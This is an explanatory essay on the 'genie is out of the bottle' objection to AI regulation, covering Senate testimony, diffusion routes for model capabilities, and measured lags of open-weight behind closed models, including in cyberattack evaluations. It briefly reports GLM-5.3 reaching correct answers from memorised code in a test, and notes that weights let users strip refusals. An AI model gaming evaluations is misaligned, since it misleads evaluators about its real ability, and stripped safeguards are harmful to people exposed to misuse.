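# The "genie is out of the bottle" objection to restricting AI, and the replies to it

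## What the objection claims

People who raise the "genie is out of the bottle" objection to restricting artificial intelligence (AI) argue that AI has already spread so far that no government can recall it, so rules meant to contain it will achieve nothing or do more harm than good. In this debate, a restriction is any rule or agreement that limits the training, release, export or use of AI models or of the chips they need. The image comes from the tale of the fisherman and the jinni in the *Thousand and One Nights*, in which the fisherman tricks the jinni back into the jar. Senators, executives and diplomats have applied the image to AI since at least 2023.

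### Dally's testimony

The clearest official statement of the argument is *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* (Dally, 2023), given to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee at a hearing on AI legislation on 12 September 2023. NVIDIA is the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI. Dally offered the senators two "foundational truths". The first was that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because the industry is international, researchers publish their algorithms, anyone can send software across the world "at the press of a button", and developers give away many tools and "foundational models", the large general-purpose models on which others build. The second was that no nation or company controls a "chokepoint" to AI development, meaning a scarce input that lets its few suppliers, or their governments, control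 a technology. Dally wrote that American chips might be the most efficient and the easiest to use, but that developers abroad had alternatives.

His conclusion is much narrower than the metaphor, which suggests that rules are useless. He wrote that efforts to make AI safe will fail unless countries cooperate on the rules, "with the participation of every major power". He also accepted domestic rules, including licences for AI services in high-risk sectors, like those already required for driving, medicine and banking.

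The premises and the conclusion fit together badly. If the first premise means that nobody can recover what has spread, then a treaty among all the major powers cannot recover it either, and cooperation can help only if something remains to govern. Dally's text, the best-known official source for the objection, suggests what that might be in a passage that people who quote the genie line tend to leave out. He distinguished models such as ChatGPT and Llama, which millions of users had already explored, from "frontier AI models", by which he meant "next-generation, gigantic-scale models" far beyond anything then available. He said these future models might have unexpected capabilities that are hard to detect, so developers must not "unleash models before they are safe".

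Dally went further under questioning than he had in writing. *Transcript* (Miller, 2023), published for the website Tech Policy Press, records Senator Jon Ossoff asking how anyone could police a dangerous model that is easy to carry around once trained. Dally agreed that the parameters of most models would fit on a large USB drive. He said government could regulate use and deployment but could hardly regulate creation, "because if people can't create them here, they'll create them somewhere else".

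Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, disputed the second premise at the same table. He called the United States the global leader in AI chips, cloud infrastructure and foundation models, and proposed export controls that would tie the three together. Dally answered that NVIDIA was not the only company making such chips ("I wish we were, but we're not"). He had an obvious interest in the point, since the Biden administration had begun to block sales of high-performance chips to China the previous October. His interest does not make the "no chokepoint" claim false, but the claim is partly about NVIDIA's competitors and should be checked against market data.

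### What can spread, and what cannot

An AI model can fit on a portable USB drive because it consists of its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or alter it, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

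Training a leading model takes very many chips working together for weeks or months. Running the finished model, which is called inference, takes far fewer, at least for a single user. So someone who could not have trained a model can still run a copy of it.

The developer decides whether that person can get the model itself or only use it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama family. Users can reach a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, only through the developer's service, and the developer can withdraw access. Closed models have usually made up most of the frontier, which ordinarily means the most capable models that exist at a given time, though Dally used the word for models that did not exist yet. The public frontier includes only released models.

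The genie metaphor fits a released open-weight model well, since nobody can find and delete every copy, but it fits a closed model poorly. Published algorithms fall somewhere in between, because nobody can unpublish them but using them still takes chips, data and skill.

### The argument in steps

Stated exactly, the objection runs:

1. Many people in many countries already hold a certain capability.
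2. Nobody can take back what so many people hold.
3. So a restriction on that capability changes nothing.

For a popular open-weight model, steps 1 and 2 are close to indisputable. Step 3 follows only with a further premise, seldom stated, that a restriction could only matter by taking the capability away from people who have it. But rules can also keep it from people who do not have it yet, make it more expensive, or punish what people do with it. A defender of the objection can fairly reply that the people most determined to do harm are also the most likely to have kept a copy. Whether that is true depends on who the dangerous users are and how skilled they are, which steps 1 to 3 do not address.

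The argument has a larger gap when people use it in politics. Step 1 is about a particular capability that has already spread, the sort that a model like Llama has, but the political conclusion is about "AI" in general, including models that no one has built. The shift is easy to miss because "it" in "you can't put it back" can refer to either.

A clear example comes from September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special representative for investment and economic cooperation, replied on X: "You can't put the genie back in the bottle." According to TASS's *Slowing AI development no longer appears possible*, he was commenting on a report about the calls by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk. The calls concerned how fast companies should make their most powerful models more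 powerful, and nobody had proposed recalling existing ones. In Kazakhstan, Zhdanov (2026) used the same image in the headline of an article on the calls, *Джинн не вернется в кувшин. Часть 1* ("The genie will not return to the jug. Part 1").

Industry representatives were calling AI inevitable before that dispute. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, including Dally, and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted statements by theme and found three understandings of AI that industry representatives kept invoking and senators took up: that its benefits will be tremendous, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve the nation. She writes that industry witnesses "frequently" suggested that nobody could avoid the development of AI, but she gives no count. One passage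 counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, while her appendix lists 21 witnesses, so industry made up roughly half of the witnesses or somewhat more.

Her quotations are more useful than her tallies. Senator Cory Booker used the genie image at the first hearing, before Dally did, and added, "Globally, it's exploding." She reads Altman as never calling AI inevitable, but speaking as if the only choice was between releasing it gradually and building it in secret, then releasing it all at once. That reading is an inference, and a sympathetic listener could think he was arguing only for gradual release.

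Leach's example of the idea shaping policy is Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings. Some experts had asked for a pause in AI development, but he said "I don't think it's going to happen", because the field was in a gold rush with few law officers about. Leach takes this as a belief in technological inevitability. It is at least as much a forecast about politics, and as a legislator Blumenthal was one of the people who could make it false. At the next hearing he announced that "there will be regulation" and proposed licences for companies doing high-risk AI development. He also used the metaphor of the horse and the barn to draw the opposite lesson from the genie objection. He said Congress should hurry, because if it let this horse out, containing it would be harder than containing social media.

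Can the objection reach future models without the slide? It can, if its defenders add a premise:

4. Whatever capability one developer reaches, many others will reach soon afterwards, and no restriction can prevent that.

This is a claim about diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to many others. Dally's point about chokepoints belongs here. If rivals everywhere can get chips, talent and published methods, holding back one company or country gains little. With step 4 in place, the objection no longer depends on AI already being out of the bottle. It also becomes a matter of degree, because "soon" is a length of time. At worst, a restriction on the frontier would then gain the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one, a lag that researchers have measured.

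### Futility, backfire and "someone else will"

People who say the genie is out of the bottle often make two different claims together: that a restriction will change nothing (the futility claim) and that it will increase the harm it is meant to reduce (the backfire claim). The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished them in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a study of two centuries of arguments against reform, calling them the futility thesis and the perversity thesis. He thought they were hard to reconcile, because perversity implies a volatile society in which every policy sets off a strong reaction, while futility implies a society governed by deep structures that no policy disturbs. A critic can make either claim against a reform, but contradicts himself if he makes both about the same measure and the same outcome.

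Suppose a rule stops R units of harmful activity where it applies. A share L of that activity moves to people or countries the rule does not reach, which economists call leakage, and each unit that moves does k times as much harm as before. Total harm then changes by R × (kL − 1). If half the activity moves and does twice the harm, kL is 1 and the rule achieves nothing. If three quarters of it moves and does twice the harm, total harm rises by half of R. The rule reduces harm whenever kL is below 1. A rule therefore cannot be both futile, which requires kL to equal 1, and counterproductive, which requires kL to be above 1. The formula leaves out delay, which matters if the activity takes years to move.

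Leach noticed a version of the contradiction in the hearings, where industry representatives described AI as inevitable but also as so fragile that anything beyond permissive rules might stall it. The two claims are consistent if AI is unstoppable worldwide but easy to damage in one country, which is probably what many of the speakers meant. A national rule would then leave the global danger unchanged while causing that country to lose its lead. This is a different argument, close to what Hirschman called the jeopardy thesis, in which a reform endangers something valuable that people already have.

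Much of the talk about competition belongs under that third heading. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN in September 2026 that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He feared that rules would have a large effect, not that they would have none. Dally had made the case in more detail at the 2023 hearing. If foreign customers cannot buy American chips, he said, they will buy others, programmers will write their software for those, and leadership will pass to, say, Singapore. This is a backfire claim only with the added premise that AI is more dangerous under foreign leadership. Dally's argument also somewhat weakens his second premise, because if software habits make it hard to switch from one company's chips, whoever supplies the dominant chips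 has some power over everyone else, at least until the habits change.

"If we don't, someone else will" is a separate argument, although it is usually made alongside the genie objection. It can apply even if nothing has spread, as long as a rival is able and willing to do the thing. It serves mainly as a reason for a company or a country to go ahead, whereas the claim that restriction is futile is a reason for a legislature not to restrict AI. An agreement that binds the rivals would fully answer "someone else will" but would do nothing about model weights already on private drives. Altman seems to have had the problem of rivals in mind in September 2026 when, according to TASS's account of a Bloomberg report, he hoped that other laboratories would join in regulating the pace of development and conceded that not all were likely to.

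Smith gave the best-known reply at the 2023 hearing, as Miller's transcript shows. He did not want to look back in retirement and say that Microsoft "did something bad because if we didn't, somebody else would". He said a company should have principles and turn down sales, and if it loses business that way, "that's the best reason in the world to lose some business". This is a persuasive account of personal responsibility, but it does not answer the objection itself, because Smith never claimed that turning down a sale would stop the buyer from getting the technology elsewhere. Woodrow Hartzog, a Boston University law professor who testified beside him, wanted legislators to ask first whether particular systems should exist at all. He said they never consider this when they accept that AI is inevitable and go straight to guardrails.

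### What a rule can restrict

The strength of the objection depends on whether a rule targets existing models, future models, chips or uses, and public debate is often vague about which.

The objection applies most naturally to rules on models that have already been released. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Washington was considering whether to restrict powerful open-source models from China over security risks and alleged theft of intellectual property. In the same article, Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, warns officials against "science fiction" fears, the phrase Dally had used three years earlier about uncontrollable AI. No American rule could remove those models from the computers that already hold them, but a rule could still stop American cloud companies from hosting them and American businesses from building on them. The objection therefore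 defeats the aim of abolishing a released model, but not more modest aims.

Most of the American bills of 2026 target future models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently ban systems that surpass human abilities across most fields, and would pause advanced development until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the department's secretary would adjust each year. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones. Casar distinguished present systems from future ones, saying "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT" in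 Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Steps 1 to 3 of the objection barely apply to a bill of this kind, because nobody yet has the capability in question, which leaves only step 4 as an argument against it.

Smith gave a hard case in 2023 that supports step 4. He told Ossoff that a giant general model is fairly easy to regulate because only one or two or ten of them exist, but that an academic might build an open-source model that does only four things well, needs far fewer chips, and can help someone design a virus. A threshold based on training operations would miss that model. Developers also need less computing each year to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold would miss more models over time, which is presumably why the bill lets the secretary change it.

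Other bills would regulate future models by lighter means, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two of them. The Frontier Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development over "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way of shutting them down. That requirement suits closed models, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot shut down other people's copies, so in practice it would affect the decision to publish. None of these bills was law by the autumn. At the federal level, there was an accord that the heads of leading AI companies and NVIDIA had signed with President Trump in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing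 AI’s worst harms* (2026), from early December, describes the accord as voluntary and expects the Democrats to have a new opportunity to set rules when they retake Congress in 2027.

Chips are physical objects that can't be copied like digital files, so a buyer who wants ten thousand has to find someone who makes them. Dally's first premise is therefore irrelevant to export controls, and the objection to them depends entirely on his second, which concerns whether buyers can find enough equally good chips elsewhere, and how soon.

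The remaining option is rules on use, which Dally himself favoured and which don't require people to give up software they already have. Congress could ban deceptive AI-generated content about candidates in federal elections, as Senators Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley proposed on the day of the 2023 hearing, even if every voter had the software at home. Hartzog wanted outright bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing and social scoring, which would bind police forces and employers regardless of what they could download. Rules on use are harder to enforce against people who hide what they do. Ossoff asked how anyone could know what people load onto a device that is offline. Hartzog answered that there are limits to what anyone will ever know, and that trying to capture the whole chain of AI would take surveillance on a scale never seen before. A state can accept those limits for fraud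 or discrimination, which it can investigate and punish afterwards, but punishment comes too late for a weapon that kills thousands, so the case for acting earlier, on models or chips, starts with such weapons.

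## How AI capabilities spread, and how far behind free models are

Step 4 of the objection is the premise that many developers soon reach whatever capability one of them has reached. Whether that is true depends on how capabilities spread and how quickly. They spread by at least five routes, which differ in what the recipient still has to supply and in whether anyone can block the route once a capability has begun to spread through it.

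### The routes

Publication is the oldest way that AI capabilities spread. A paper that describes a better way to train models reaches every competent laboratory at once. The leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, but engineers change employers and rivals work out the methods themselves. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead with a new technique, and the others identify the advance, reverse-engineer it and close the gap. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed this pattern. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight one, R1, on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had not published its method, but o1-preview had shown that such a method existed. A rule could stop a company from publishing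 its next method, but it could not undo the publication of earlier ones.

Released weights are much easier to use than a published method, because the training is already done. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that developers who publish weights permanently lose the ability to watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, choose the users or withdraw the model. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards. AISI calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible", but the same permanence is useful to honest users, because no supplier can change or discontinue a model that they run themselves.

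Released weights can also serve as a starting point for further training. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was one of the strongest open-weight models of the summer of 2026. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that it used the same base model as its June model, GLM-5.2, and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the long and expensive main run. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone modify it, so another group with enough chips and skill could in principle have tried something similar.

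Model weights can also spread without the developer's consent. Meta shared its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers in February 2023, but about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum, where anyone could download them. A government or criminal gang that steals weights has more reason to keep them to itself, and if it does, only one more actor gains the capability. Nobody can undo a theft, though developers can make theft harder with better security. Theft is also the only way outsiders could get a model that its developer has never offered to anyone.

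Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This avoids much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model, but the developer still needs a decent model to start from and chips to train it on. Cloutier and colleagues mention distillation as a special reason why "nothing stays secret forever". Outsiders can't easily tell how much of an open model's progress comes from distillation, because a company that has broken a rival's terms of service is unlikely to disclose it. Distillation is the easiest of the five routes to interrupt because it requires querying the stronger model. The owner of a closed model can shut suspicious accounts, limit how much anyone may ask, or offer the model to only a few customers, but can't recover answers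 that have already been collected.

AI capabilities spread as computing gets cheaper, even if the leading company guards its model's weights perfectly. Chips improve, and more efficient algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability every year. A model that only a giant company can afford to train today comes within reach of a university some years later. Nobody can reverse this, because thousands of people have the knowledge, though governments can influence who gets the chips.

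### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

Falling costs need not erase a lead, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They describe two effects of more efficient training. More people can afford to reach a given level of capability (the access effect), and everyone's budget, including the leaders', buys a better model than before (the performance effect). Those with the most chips therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, while older capabilities spread to people with far fewer chips.

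Suppose that training a model with some capability takes 10,000 chips today, and that the computing required falls by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years, it takes 10,000 / *g*ᵗ chips. Ten chips are enough once *g*ᵗ reaches 1,000, which happens after ln 1,000 / ln *g* years. Estimates of *g* range from 3 to 60, probably in part because some researchers count only savings in the main training run, while others also include improvements in data and post-training. The last column applies the same formula to a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips.

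| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until 10 chips are enough | Time until a rival with 1,000 chips can train the model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 3.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | about 7 months |

If the computing power needed to train a given model falls 6-fold each year, a small firm with ten chips could train today's leading model in just under four years. By then, a company that had kept its 10,000 chips and bought no more could train a model that would take 10 million chips today. It would still have a thousand times the small firm's computing power, as it does now. How reassuring that is depends on the harm in question. If ten determined people could do something terrible with today's leading capability, it matters when they get it, and someone else's better model helps only if it is useful for defence.

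The calculation leaves out several factors, some of which would shorten the times and others lengthen them. It holds the chips constant, although later chips will be faster, which would shorten the times. It counts only the final training run, leaving out the earlier experiments, which also need computing, data and skilled people. It assumes that the gain continues at a steady rate over a thousandfold reduction, but ten chips may not have enough memory to hold a large model. Companies also keep some efficiency improvements secret, so outsiders may progress more slowly than the best laboratories. Anyone who downloads a finished model does not need to train one.

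Two real models suggest how much the other routes contribute. The research organisation Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though it marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative. If both estimates are right, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 less than six months after its release, using about an eleventh of the computing.

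Even if efficiency had improved 60-fold a year, the compute required would have fallen only sevenfold in that time. The GPT-5 estimate may be too high, or OpenAI may have had ways to reach the same score with less compute. If neither is true, Moonshot probably got help from copied methods or distillation. The Sanders and Casar bill, which has a starting threshold of 10²⁵ operations, would not cover Kimi K2.5, although the model scored within two points of the previous summer's frontier.

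### How researchers calculate the lag

The basic way to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones is to take the best open-weight model on a given day, note its score on a test, and find the first day on which the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high. The lag is the time between the two days.

The newest measurement, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model that the American company Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model, so any measurement depends on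 the date it is taken. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. At earlier releases Raschka found lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Epoch AI deals with the timing problem by measuring the lag on each day and averaging the results. Its estimate of 29 May 2026 covers 1 January to 28 May. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with an earlier closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under that rule, the average lag was four months. If the open model's central score had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag was six months.

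The rule favors open models, and the gap in points is more consistent with the stricter figure. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months since January 2023, or more exactly 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. Unlike the May estimate, this one compared when open and closed models reached each level of the index. The lag varied widely. By Epoch's count, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 only after about 14 months, but Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model in the summer of 2024. The May estimate of four months is well inside the earlier interval, so the increase is weak evidence that the gap widened.

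### The measurements

The UK's AI Security Institute has published the most detailed comparison in a single field, cyberattack. Its July 2026 tests covered two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June and DeepSeek V4-Pro from April. The first set had 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and cryptography. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from work for a technically minded novice to work for a specialist with over ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

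AISI also tested the models on simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack alone. One test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the cyber frontier.

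AISI's headline range of four to seven months describes the best open model at the time, and V4-Pro trailed by more than that on the long attack. The leading models were also further ahead than the lag in months might suggest. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly finished the whole simulation.

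AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer of them and because a model may stall from either poor planning or a lack of hacking skill. The networks also had no human defenders.

The open models did best on cost. At list prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI did not run the open models on their developers' own services, so its real costs may have differed from these figures. Even so, with a gap this large, a user with a fixed budget can make many more attempts than early users of the closed model could make with the same capability.

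In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The tests covered cyber, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). In July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 had probably been the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Tabbit, a website that summarised the assessment, reports that CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and on cyber to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind in general and about four on cyber, which agrees with AISI's results on short tasks.

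AISI warned that its results did not show whether open models would repeat the sudden improvement it had seen in April 2026 in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports a test that gives a partial answer. The test included GLM-5.3, an open model that Z.ai released in August, and had models try to build complete attacks on the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a near match after about four months. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, ran the test. It may have commercial reasons both to exaggerate and to play down GLM-5.3's performance, since it might like regulators to worry about open weights but would hardly want customers to think that a cheaper rival was as good.

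Broader measurements put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), finds that it scores as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen long attack scenarios, and the model finished three of them at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model, and that the company had seen the same progression in closed models from GPT-5.2 onwards. GPT-5.2 came out eight months before GLM-5.3.

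Open models lag by similar amounts outside hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of findings, includes a test from September 2026 in which models reasoned about furniture assembly from photographs of half-built IKEA pieces. Open models were about seven months behind. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, gives a general estimate of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

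| When | Who measured | What the test covered | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, most of the year | AISI | Cyber | Releases from January to September | 6 to 10 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall index | Best open models since 2023 | 3 months |
| Late 2025 | AISI | General, from outside data | Leading open models | 4 to 8 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
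| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall index | Best open models since January | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | Leading open models | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Overall index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
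| December 2026 | Raschka | Overall index | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

It is harder to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's cyber figures fell between 2025 and July 2026, though Barry's later estimate, from a different set of tests, would fit the figures for either period. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and claim that open models have taken half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. Their last two figures are 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. The 4.8 months is how long Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 took to overtake Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2 had beaten Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and no open model passed GPT-5.2 for six months. If GPT-5.2 is the benchmark for the agent era, the lag did not halve.

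Extrapolating the trend has already failed once. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extrapolated the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on that date. He did not take the forecast very seriously, because when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure of 93 days dates from 3 December 2026, so the gap had not closed by then.

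Headlines based on a single test are even less reliable. When PYMNTS published *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, but it was two months behind on Raschka's general measure.

### Where the numbers may be wrong

The most serious doubt about these estimates is that public benchmarks may understate the lag. Their questions may end up in a model's training data, or a developer may train its model on tasks that closely resemble them. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, probably because developers of open models work harder to raise public scores, so its four-month estimate may be too low. A 2026 comparison using eight private and nine public benchmarks put open models eight to ten months behind on the private ones and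 four to six on the public ones. It also found that the lag had been smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since, which contradicts the claim that open models are steadily catching up.

Private tests have problems too. Some closed developers have had access to questions that were meant to be secret, which would exaggerate their lead. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where small faults can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But Epoch's warning and the private-benchmark comparison suggest the real gap is nearer the upper half of the table than the lower.

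Memorised answers affect closed models as well. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security reports that code the model recalled from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, and that Irregular had seen closed models do the same. PYMNTS reports that Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index in November so that laboratories cannot train on most of it.

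A model that scores higher on tests is not always more useful, either. Cloutier and colleagues concede that Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their combination of tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it. They also point out that open models now handle many of the same coding tasks, and that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March.

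These figures leave out unreleased models. Every measurement starts when the public can use a closed model, but the developer has had it for longer. OpenAI had GPT-4 for 218 days between the end of training and release, according to Cloutier and colleagues, who estimate a delay of 114 days for the model behind Claude Fable 5 if its training ended in mid-February 2026. Measuring from the end of training should widen the gap only by the difference between closed and open developers' delays, because open developers also test their models before release. Raschka and Epoch AI both note that closed laboratories may have stronger models than the ones they sell, though outsiders can only guess how much stronger.

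Last, people who download a model still have to run it. Epoch AI's table lists Kimi K2, from July 2025, at about a trillion weights, which fill a terabyte of memory at one byte per weight. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes, so it would take 32 of them just to hold the model. Companies and governments can buy such hardware, but most individuals would rent it, and the owner of a rented server can refuse customers and keep records. That weakens the claim that everyone has the capability as soon as a developer publishes weights.

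The hardware needed to run the largest free models keeps individuals from having similar capabilities only for a while, because smaller models improve too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier. An individual with a gaming computer was therefore up to a year behind the frontier, compared with a few months for a company with its own servers.

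### What a lag of months refutes

Even a short lag refutes the simplest version of the objection, that AI as a whole is already out. On 3 December 2026, anyone could download a model about as good as Claude Fable 5.1. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index, against 337 for the best downloadable one. Step 1 of the argument, that many people already hold the capability, was therefore true of what the best public models could do at the start of September, but not of the capabilities added since.

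Step 4 holds up fairly well against the measurements. Its defenders can argue that the lag of three to eight months in the same table counts as "soon", and it is certainly soon compared with the pace of lawmaking. In the three years after Dally's hearing, Congress passed no licensing law for AI developers, while open models overtook every model that existed when the hearing began. If a restriction can only delay the spread of a capability by the length of the lag, the delay alone has to justify it.

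The lag does not measure how much time restricting the leaders would gain, though, because researchers measured it while the leaders were releasing new models every few weeks and the followers were learning from each one. If the leaders stopped at some level, open models would probably reach it within months, and their developers would then have to find the next advance themselves, without stronger models to imitate or distil. They might slow down a great deal, or they might not, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai employ capable researchers and would have a chance to take the lead.

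When Llama 3.1 matched the best closed models in July 2024, no open model then pulled ahead, and seven weeks later OpenAI advanced the frontier again with its first reasoning models. This is only a hint, because seven weeks is too short to show much. The disagreement about step 4 therefore depends largely on how good the followers are at their own research, which can't be learned by measuring how far behind they are.

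A free model can be dangerous even if it lags behind the leading models. By Barry's measure, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber in October 2026. That month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. By then, restricting closed models could not have kept that capability from people who already had GLM-5.3. Those who still favor restriction have to argue that it gives defenders time to prepare before such a model arrives, or that it can still limit capabilities no open model has yet.

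## Models that have not been trained or released

Only step 4 of the objection, the premise that others will soon build similar models whatever the rules say, can apply to a model that nobody has trained or one whose weights have never left its developer's servers. The usual reply is that leading models have to be trained in very large data centres, which governments can find.

### Before and after training

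Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes in the paper *The Closing Window* (August 2026) that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the calculations, while a few GPUs can run the finished model.

Inspectors enforcing a ban on training a model have to find one site, or a handful. Enforcing a ban on using the finished model may mean finding thousands of small sites, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training does. At ten chips per copy, the chips for one 100,000-chip training run could instead run 10,000 copies.

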